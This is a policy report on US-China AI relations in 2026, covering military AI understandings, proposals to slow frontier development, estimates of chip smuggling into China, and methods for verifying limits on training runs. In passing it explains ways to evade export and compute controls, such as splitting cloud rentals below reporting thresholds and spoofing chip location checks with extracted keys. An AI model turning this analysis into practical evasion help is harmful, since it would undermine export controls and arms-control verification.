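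After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this understanding. One covers "any military decisions", while the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A system that automatically shot down an incoming drone might break the first version but not the second.

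No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account may well be accurate, but other officials have little to hold either president to.

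The understanding also resembles the 2024 nuclear statement in that both governments may already want humans to control major military decisions. Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. It would not stop either country from training a more capable model.

It is still unclear whether the AI talks planned for November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks were still due on November 17. By December 5, English-language news outlets had reported neither a session nor a cancellation.

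The silence is a little surprising because China's commerce ministry announced a trade working group on agriculture that met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Officials may have postponed the AI session or treated the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Or they may have met quietly, since the lack of reports is only weak evidence against that.

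### Should the two governments discuss pacing?

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should ask China directly whether it was open to slowing frontier development. The two governments would only have to recognise that losing control of AI could harm them both, even if they did not trust each other. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could, for example, threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

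It proposed that the two sides:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- create a working group on pacing and announce its next meeting
- declare that companies and researchers should publish their work on aligning and controlling AI
- have the presidents jointly affirm their concern about losing control

The September summit produced the channel and a date for another AI exchange, but no public commitment to discuss pacing. Neither government has published an agreed definition of a genuine threat.

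American leaders have given different reasons for refusing to slow down. On September 8 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real reason, a credible Chinese offer to slow down could change the American position. But Trump said after the Washington summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead and intended to stay there. A Chinese offer would do little to change his mind, since he already saw Chinese interest in restraint as an attempt to stop American progress.

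Many Chinese observers have the same suspicion about the United States. According to Geopolitechs, some believe Washington negotiates when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. American chip controls make it easier to believe that a safety agreement is another way to contain China. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that a new restriction on Chinese access to AI chips took effect the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. American officials can answer that they had security reasons for the rule, but a Chinese official deciding whether to accept limits on training would still notice the timing.

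Some Chinese experts have set out terms they could accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and to confine the talks to serious risks. But Cai says China would reject rules that the United States had written alone. Many saw a post by the state broadcaster CCTV as a signal of China's conditions for the September talks. The post called on the United States to separate genuine threats from technological competition, publish the rules for its own companies and let outsiders audit them.

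The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has already met much of this demand. The government restricted Anthropic's models for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a limited release, while Chinese open models faced no such limits in the United States. This is good evidence that American officials are willing to restrain American companies. The White House would reassure China more by publishing its framework for frontier models, since Chinese officials cannot check rules they have not seen.

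China might use talks on pacing only to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks Beijing's goal in the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". That risk is a good reason to keep other policies in place during the talks, but a weaker reason to avoid talking, because a few meetings take little effort and would show whether the two sides can even agree on a definition.

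The proposal to publish alignment research needs the least trust, and the United States could begin before the next summit. The Center for American Progress argues that American companies might benefit from sharing this research even if Chinese companies did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would make everyone safer. This is probably true of methods for keeping a model under human control. Some of that research could also help a competitor make its models more useful, so companies would need to decide case by case what to publish.

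## Why are chips, computing time and know-how harder to observe than money?

If the United States and China ever traded slower AI development for better access to chips, each would want to know whether the other had kept its side of the deal. Governments have spent decades learning to track money, so their methods are a useful standard for judging how well they could track chips and models and check promises to hold back.

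### What makes money visible

A dollar is worth the same whoever holds it, which makes money easy to add up. Most large payments also pass through banks, which are licensed and far fewer than their customers. When a company in Singapore pays one in Taiwan, the buyer's bank records the money going out and the seller's bank records it coming in, so an investigator can compare the two records.

Banks are also legally required to find out who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, details about the sender and recipient travel with a wire transfer. CGAP, a group that promotes financial inclusion, explains that each bank along the way can read these details, and so can the police. By the end of 2030, changes that FATF (2025) announced will standardise the details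 for personal transfers abroad of more than $1,000 or €1,000 and make clear which institution is responsible for supplying them.

Plenty of money still goes unnoticed. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, recently dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transactions and on cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites detection rates of only 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

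### Why is it hard to count chips?

Chips share some of the features that make money easier to observe. Nobody can copy a chip, and Nvidia knows which companies it sells to. But its records may end with the first buyer, who can put the chips into servers and sell those to someone else.

Even the world total of AI chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates it mainly from company revenue, prices, analysts' figures and media reports. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error involving Oracle's chips that had inflated its total by the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, or 5%. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China. Figures for China are even less reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese systems as a minimum, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because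 they had too little information.

Customs records are of limited help in tracking chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips of all kinds to meet its needs, but official figures put its share of world chip imports at 3%. This is probably because most chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers record under other headings.

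Chips also lack a common unit as good as the dollar. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a buyer may care more about memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic, to comply with American controls, but gave it fast memory, which is useful for running finished models. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. At the H100's release price, the same money would have bought about 530,000 H100s. An estimate based only on spending would therefore greatly overstate the buyers' computing power, and even the correct figure for computing power would understate how useful the chips were.

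### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Combining two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's.

One method is to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. The total is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips,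 roughly 50,000, could be in China, but their absence from Malaysia does not prove it.

Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false allegations and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more, and it is very uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 of the chips in known cases had really reached China, a 10% detection rate would imply a total of 2 million, and an 80% rate would imply 250,000.

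The guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, both of which leave financial records. If chips are harder to trace than money, the true rate could be lower and the total smuggled higher. But investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments.

The other method starts with the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

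The dealer method comes from researchers at CNAS. In a separate check, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for individual cards. That implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable, which seems fair, since sellers can exaggerate and two sellers can list the same chips.

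Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

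The CNAS figure is lower largely because it leaves out 2025. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ mainly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI counts about a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk but nearly 50% more computing power, because it thinks a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster models. The overlap between the ranges only mildly confirms the estimates, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

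Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents.

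Two trading countries each record the goods that pass between them, somewhat as two banks each record a transfer. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries can value the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from, and nobody has to reconcile their figures.

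American officials also struggle to monitor chips that reach China legally. Companies that buy H200s under licence must limit resale and keep out unauthorised remote users. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) warns that the United States has little ability to check whether they comply once the chips are in China.

### What can banks see of a chip sale?

Governments also ask banks to look for chip smugglers, since smugglers have to pay for their chips. In a November 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS gave banks a keyword to include when reporting customers they suspected of evading export controls. FinCEN said the notice focused on advanced and critical technologies.

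A bank that finances a shipment may know a good deal about it. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* mentions certificates stating how the buyer will use the goods, export documents, and payment messages that name the other parties. Two earlier alerts about exports to Russia led to reports of nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This shows that banks can produce leads, but it doesn't show how many of those leads were right or how well the method works for AI chips.

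A bank that handles a payment for chips sees the paperwork but not the goods. The Chinese universities in the C4ADS study got their chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars, through companies without the relevant credentials. A bank handling one of those payments might have seen only a university equipping a laboratory. Smugglers can also mislabel the chips on the invoice. By the time an investigator reads a bank's report, the chips may be running in another country.

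Some transfers of chips involve no payment for a bank to notice. A company can move servers between its own data centres, and a government can lend chips to an ally. Bank records are therefore most useful for working out whom to question about chips that are already missing.

### Who keeps track of rented computing time?

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models back to China. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so customs officers had no chip shipment to stop.

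The data centre's operator would have known how much computing the engineers used. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Rented computing time is therefore easier to measure and control than an exported chip, if the cloud company cooperates.

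Governments don't routinely see cloud companies' rental records, and no cloud company publishes how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is based on the capacity left over after other customers' use.

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. The companies would check the identity of anyone renting a large amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. American cloud companies had no general duty to do this in 2023.

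The American rule of November 2026 introduces something similar for foreign data centres by requiring chip suppliers to have evidence that those centres check their customers. According to the National Law Review, the records should cover whether Chinese companies indirectly own a customer, and suppliers must warn buyers that the rule also applies to later changes of use. The rule also has a link to financial regulation, since BIS (2026) says it was written "by and at the direction of" the National Security Council and the Treasury, which oversees banks' suspicious activity reports.

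As with bank checks, customers can avoid these checks by splitting a large transaction into small ones. If a Shanghai company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, every rental would be below the threshold of about 750. Used together for one training run, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Coordinating distant sites would slow the run down. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together sites that share resources and balance their work as a single system. BIS might therefore argue that the ten sites had become linked, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

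Tang and Tran report a similar concern from a group of export control specialists. If a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the government might need to set its threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies might then have to compare payment details and working patterns across accounts, including those of law-abiding universities and start-ups. Some of the specialists thought a carefully chosen threshold would still not affect most customers, because frontier training uses so much more computing than ordinary research.

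Know-your-customer rules also assume that the customer and the provider are different companies. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, it keeps the records that a government would use to check it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same duties to companies that use their own computing power. This would produce records, but there would be no second company's figures to check them against.

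### What does a data centre's electricity use reveal?

A large data centre is hard to hide, and an outsider may be able to estimate how much electricity it uses. The outsider could tell little from that estimate about whether a developer was keeping to a limit on training, as the following example shows with round, illustrative numbers.

Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts for 90 days. If each H100-class chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site holds about 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so if every chip is training one model, the total is:

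100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The site could draw the same 140 megawatts whether its training run is above or below Belfield's threshold of 10^26 operations. If all the chips are training the model, the run uses three times the threshold. If only a quarter are training it while the rest answer customers' questions, the run uses about 0.8 × 10^26 operations.

To tell them apart, an observer would need to know whether more than about a third of the chips were training. Timing matters too, because the whole site could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days and spend the other 61 serving customers. The age of the chips also matters. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading systems has doubled every nine months and their power needs every 13. At those rates, the computing from each megawatt grows by about a third a year.

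The operator could probably answer most of these questions. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can use technical data they can already collect to learn to tell training from inference and to measure how much computing a job has used. The companies could not confirm finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data. The difficulty for an outside government is getting the operator's figures and deciding whether to believe them.

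### Can anyone keep track of weights, access, know-how and restraint?

Model weights are much harder to track than the chips used to train them. Even a very large model fits on a few portable drives, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. The developer might find an unusual transfer in its logs, but it cannot tell from them how many copies a thief made afterwards. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on some weights, but the November 2026 rule removed them, according to the National Law Review.

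Access to a closed model leaves a much better record, because the developer's servers handle every request. The developer can count requests and close accounts, but it may not know who is using an account. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to keep foreigners off its models, the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Customers can also share an account, resell access through their own app, or collect the model's answers to train another model.

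Sharing know-how often leaves no record. When an engineer explains a better training method to a new employer, the old employer still has it too. The method might take ten minutes to describe and save millions of dollars' worth of computing. A visa, a work contract or a conference programme can show that two people had the chance to talk, but not what they said. If the new employer's models then improve, the reason could instead be better data or more chips.

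Restraint is the hardest to observe because, when it works, nothing happens. The public knows about OpenAI's pause in September because OpenAI announced it. If the company had said nothing, outsiders would have struggled to distinguish the pause from a technical fault or a decision to use the chips for something else. OpenAI has proposed a common limit on how well models predict text, which would at least make restraint measurable, but the developer would do the measuring.

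To confirm restraint, an observer would need evidence that the developer could have gone further and chose not to. That evidence might include idle chips together with an internal decision to cancel a training run. A government that wanted credit for the decision would also have to show that the developer would not have cancelled the run anyway.

| | Who keeps a record? | Can someone count it? | Can the holder copy it? | Can the holder resell it? | What would count as seeing it? |
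|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Banks on both sides | Yes, in a common currency | No | Passes freely from person to person | Matching payment records |
| Chips | The maker, early buyers and customs | Yes, if they can find them | No | Yes | Finding identified chips at a known site |
| Rented computing time | The cloud company | Yes, from its usage records | No | Yes, through a middleman | Usage records tied to the real customer |
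| Model weights | The developer, until someone takes a copy | Rarely, once copies spread | Yes, perfectly | Yes | Finding a copy or a record of the transfer |
| Access to a model | The developer | Yes, as accounts and requests | No, but answers can help train another model | Yes, by sharing an account | Logs tied to a real person or organisation |
| Know-how | Often nobody | No | Yes, by teaching it | Yes, by consulting or changing jobs | Notes or witnesses; better results are only a hint |
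| Restraint | The developer or government holding back | Only against an agreed limit | No | No | Evidence that it could have gone further and chose not to |

### Why are favours between governments hard to audit?

Governments often repay each other with favours instead of money. In the uranium deal of 1944, the buyers promised Belgium a share "on fair terms" in any commercial power they produced from its ore. Nobody could look up the price of that promise or say when it would be due.

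A deal over AI chips could leave little trace in public budgets. Suppose the United States moves an ally to the front of the queue for 10,000 advanced chips, and the ally agrees to inspect re-exported servers for three years. The ally's data centres pay Nvidia the usual price, so the invoice looks like any other. The ally benefits from earlier delivery, which appears in neither government's budget. If the United States gave the ally money instead, Congress would normally have to approve the spending, and auditors could trace it.

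The value of each favour also changes before the deal is finished. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 10,000 chips that arrive a year late will be only 40% as large a share of new supply as they would have been on time. The ally, meanwhile, returns the favour gradually by carrying out inspections. If it has done few after six months, an auditor may not know whether it is breaking its promise or still hiring inspectors.

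The two governments may disagree about how much each gave. The ally might consider its inspections a major concession because they anger China, while American officials think it should have been inspecting the servers anyway. Such differences can make a deal possible, since Washington may give up very little by granting a place in the queue that the ally values highly. But with no market price to compare the two contributions, both governments can also believe they have given more than they received.

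Malaysia's case shows how little outsiders can learn about a real exchange between governments. Its trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules, but the United States still added it to its licence list in November 2026. Outsiders do not know whether the United States had promised anything in return, so they cannot tell whether it broke a promise.

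One country can do another a favour by buying its goods. Tang and Tran suggest that Beijing might use its approval of H200 imports as leverage in wider bargaining with Washington. If it did, a rise in Chinese orders could be a diplomatic concession, but customs records would show only that more chips had arrived.

Governments could make such deals easier to audit by describing each favour in physical terms, with a date. An auditor with access to the records can check promises such as "ten thousand chips by June 30" and "40 inspections every quarter" without pricing either. The auditor could then tell legislators whether both sides had delivered, and leave them to judge whether the exchange was worth making.

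## Could governments detect cheating, and would a quiet bargain hold?

An auditor who is allowed into a data centre can confirm that ten thousand chips arrived by June 30. In a tacit bargain, no government has agreed to let auditors in, so each government has to rely on what it can see from outside.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how easily governments could check compliance with several kinds of agreement. Governments could already check whether partners were misusing resources pooled for a shared project. They could also check a transfer of chips, if the sender could tolerate some risk of misuse. They could not yet check rules about the computations inside each other's data centres, although Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort would make this possible. A quiet deal to share chips would therefore be easier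 to police than a quiet deal to limit AI computations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two parts. A verifier has to confirm that a country's declarations about its data centres are true and within the rules, and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing power. A cheater will pick whichever part is easier to evade. If false records had a 90% chance of being exposed and a hidden data centre had only a 20% chance, a careful cheater would build the hidden data centre.

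The table combines their judgements with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware methods from usable today to speculative.

| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | Is it ready? | Does it work without the other side's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and new construction | None | Yes, for large sites | Yes |
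| Spying and intercepted messages | Potentially any violation | None that the other side grants | Yes, but reliability is unknown | Yes |
| Chip registers | Where new chips go and which are missing | Records from makers, sellers and owners | Trade data now, a full register fairly soon | Partly, since supplier countries can record their own sales |
| Location checks | A chip's approximate position | Software on the chip and a network connection | Fairly soon, though a state might defeat them | Partly, since sellers can demand them before export |
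| Inspections | How many chips a site holds and whether any leave | Entry to the site | Yes | No |
| Records of workloads | What the chips computed | Logs, and often code and data | Billing records now; records that resist cheating need research | No |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff who may talk to foreigners | Yes, but reliability is unknown | No |
| Whistleblowing | Anything an insider knows | A safe way to report | Yes, but reliability is unknown | Partly, since a foreign government can offer rewards or asylum |

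### What can a government see from outside?

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that such a site stands out because of its cooling. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller sites are harder to identify this way, since a site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

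Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that wanted to hide a site would also try harder than the owners of those four. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

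At 40% of full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach 10^24 operations, 29 days to reach 10^25 and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Satellites could therefore help governments enforce a limit of 10^26, but would be of little use for enforcing the MIRI treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24. Several hidden sites could also share one training run.

Governments can look for missing chips as well as buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

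Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips, while data centres can be split across scattered sites that work together. The United States and Taiwan could keep records of the chips they supply without asking China, but those records would not cover Huawei's production.

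None of this shows what a known data centre is computing. Spies and hackers may learn a great deal, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could reliably follow all the computations in a rival's data centres. A tacit bargain would therefore be most likely to hold if it limited something visible, such as the construction of very large data centres.

Coe and Vaynman found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered the building of large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage. A tacit limit on training runs would be much harder to monitor from outside.

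### What would cooperation add?

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet. Inspections take a lot of people, though, and counting the chips doesn't reveal how the owner uses them.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

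Workload records could show what the chips were doing. The operator would declare how it had used its chips, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the work to check the declared results. The operator would then have to show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

This takes great precision at a large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a verifier confirmed 95% of them, the other 5%, run at 40% of full speed, would still allow about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as GPT-4 took to train. That level of verification could support a limit of 10^26 operations at that site, but not one of 10^25.

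Software can also look for signs of training in data such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to disguise its work.

Special hardware could make records harder to fake. Some devices would sit outside the chips and intercept the data passing between them or measure their power use, while others would use security features inside the chips. Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. Harack and colleagues thought designing and installing outside devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around both kinds until research had made substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four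 more years to spread widely.

The longer estimates seem safer to plan around, since Ansari found in April 2026 that the methods treaties need most were also the least mature. Rapid growth would at least help new hardware spread. If total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would provide only about 15% of it in two years. That would still be far more than a secret training run needs.

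Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware, but they depend on how loyal or frightened the staff are. In the Toshiba case, a whistleblower came forward only after the Soviet Union had the machines. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would probably expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones, and American negotiators would certainly notice this.

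### Why might an honest government refuse inspectors?

Rivals in an arms race could often agree on the same balance of power at a lower cost, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

Inspectors need enough access to notice cheating, but the same access may help their government win a later war or arms race. If any access that would reveal cheating is also too dangerous for the inspected government to allow, the two governments cannot make a deal, even if both would keep it.

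After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, and the superpowers allowed inspections in the rare cases where these would reveal little else. The researchers chose these cases, but the three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

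The same problem applies to AI data centres. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and what they are running. The monitor could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading developer trains its models.

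Daley compares large AI clusters with two cases from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. A large AI cluster is fairly easy to find, like a silo, but like a fermenter it can be put to harmless or dangerous uses.

### Can technology protect the secrets?

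The most promising technical reply is to let a computer examine the sensitive material and tell the inspectors only the result. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. While a model trains, the hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and software involved. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would no longer match it.
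2. The developer sends the encrypted material to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the code, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted similar confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A test between rivals would be much harder. Ansari's review found that existing security features on AI chips did not yet work across the many chips used in a frontier training run.

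Each government would also have to trust the other's chips. American officials might suspect a hidden flaw in a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials one in an Nvidia chip. Neither could rule this out by inspection, because examining the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. That would remove one serious obstacle, but it would not help anyone find undeclared clusters.

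Governments may also want to keep the location of their chips secret, because a rival that knew it could target them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in sealed, monitored containers that their owner could move to undisclosed places. Generals might not accept a foreign monitoring device in such a container.

Daley goes further, objecting that even a simple series of test results may show how often a developer runs experiments, and that gaps in the records may show when its chips fail. The other side can store these results and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder.

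That risk is real but seems greater for military sites than for commercial ones. A developer mainly wants to protect its weights, data and methods, and these techniques were designed to do that. A military may want to conceal that a data centre exists at all. Governments could leave military sites out of an agreement, but they could then evade it by moving restricted work to those sites.

Governments also have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because technology cannot settle that question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientist had calculated that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Governments negotiating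 over AI might likewise ban only what they can detect.

### When does holding back pay?

A simple model shows how good detection has to be. Suppose two governments decide in each period whether to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R. A government that cheats undetected gets T, and each gets P in every period after the bargain collapses. Let q be the chance of catching a cheater in each period, and d the weight a government gives the next period relative to the current one.

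Cheating for one period gains T − R. If the other side notices, the cheater loses R − P in every later period, which is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Holding back pays if the chance of detection multiplied by this loss is at least as large as the gain:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat repeatedly until it is caught. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cheating gains it 2 now and risks losing it 2 in every later period.

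| Weight on the next period (d) | Value today of the later losses | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

A government that cares a lot about the future will keep to the bargain even if it would probably get away with cheating. If the weight it gives the future, d, is only 0.5, it will keep to the bargain only if cheating is certain to be detected. Below 0.5, no amount of monitoring is enough to deter it.

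The payoffs are invented, but d matters for AI. Suppose a government gives next year 95% of the weight it gives this year, and sees a 20% chance that someone will gain a decisive lead before then, making punishment useless. Its d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the chance of detection needs to be about 32%. If it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50%, d falls to 0.475 and the bargain fails. This calculation is simplified, because a decisive lead would also make cheating more rewarding. Even at d = 0.9, raising T from 5 to 15 raises the necessary chance of detection from 11% to 67%.

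*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than people often assume, partly because cyberattacks could erase much of a country's lead. If governments believed this, restraint would be easier to sustain. But the model depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Daley points out that a country expecting a large, lasting advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring that would weaken that advantage.

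Faster checks help because, as Harack and colleagues note, responding sooner has the same effect as making governments more patient. For a government with d = 0.5 over a year, detection must be certain if its rival can detect and punish cheating only once a year. If the rival can do so every month, about a 6% chance of detection each month is enough, or 52% over the year.

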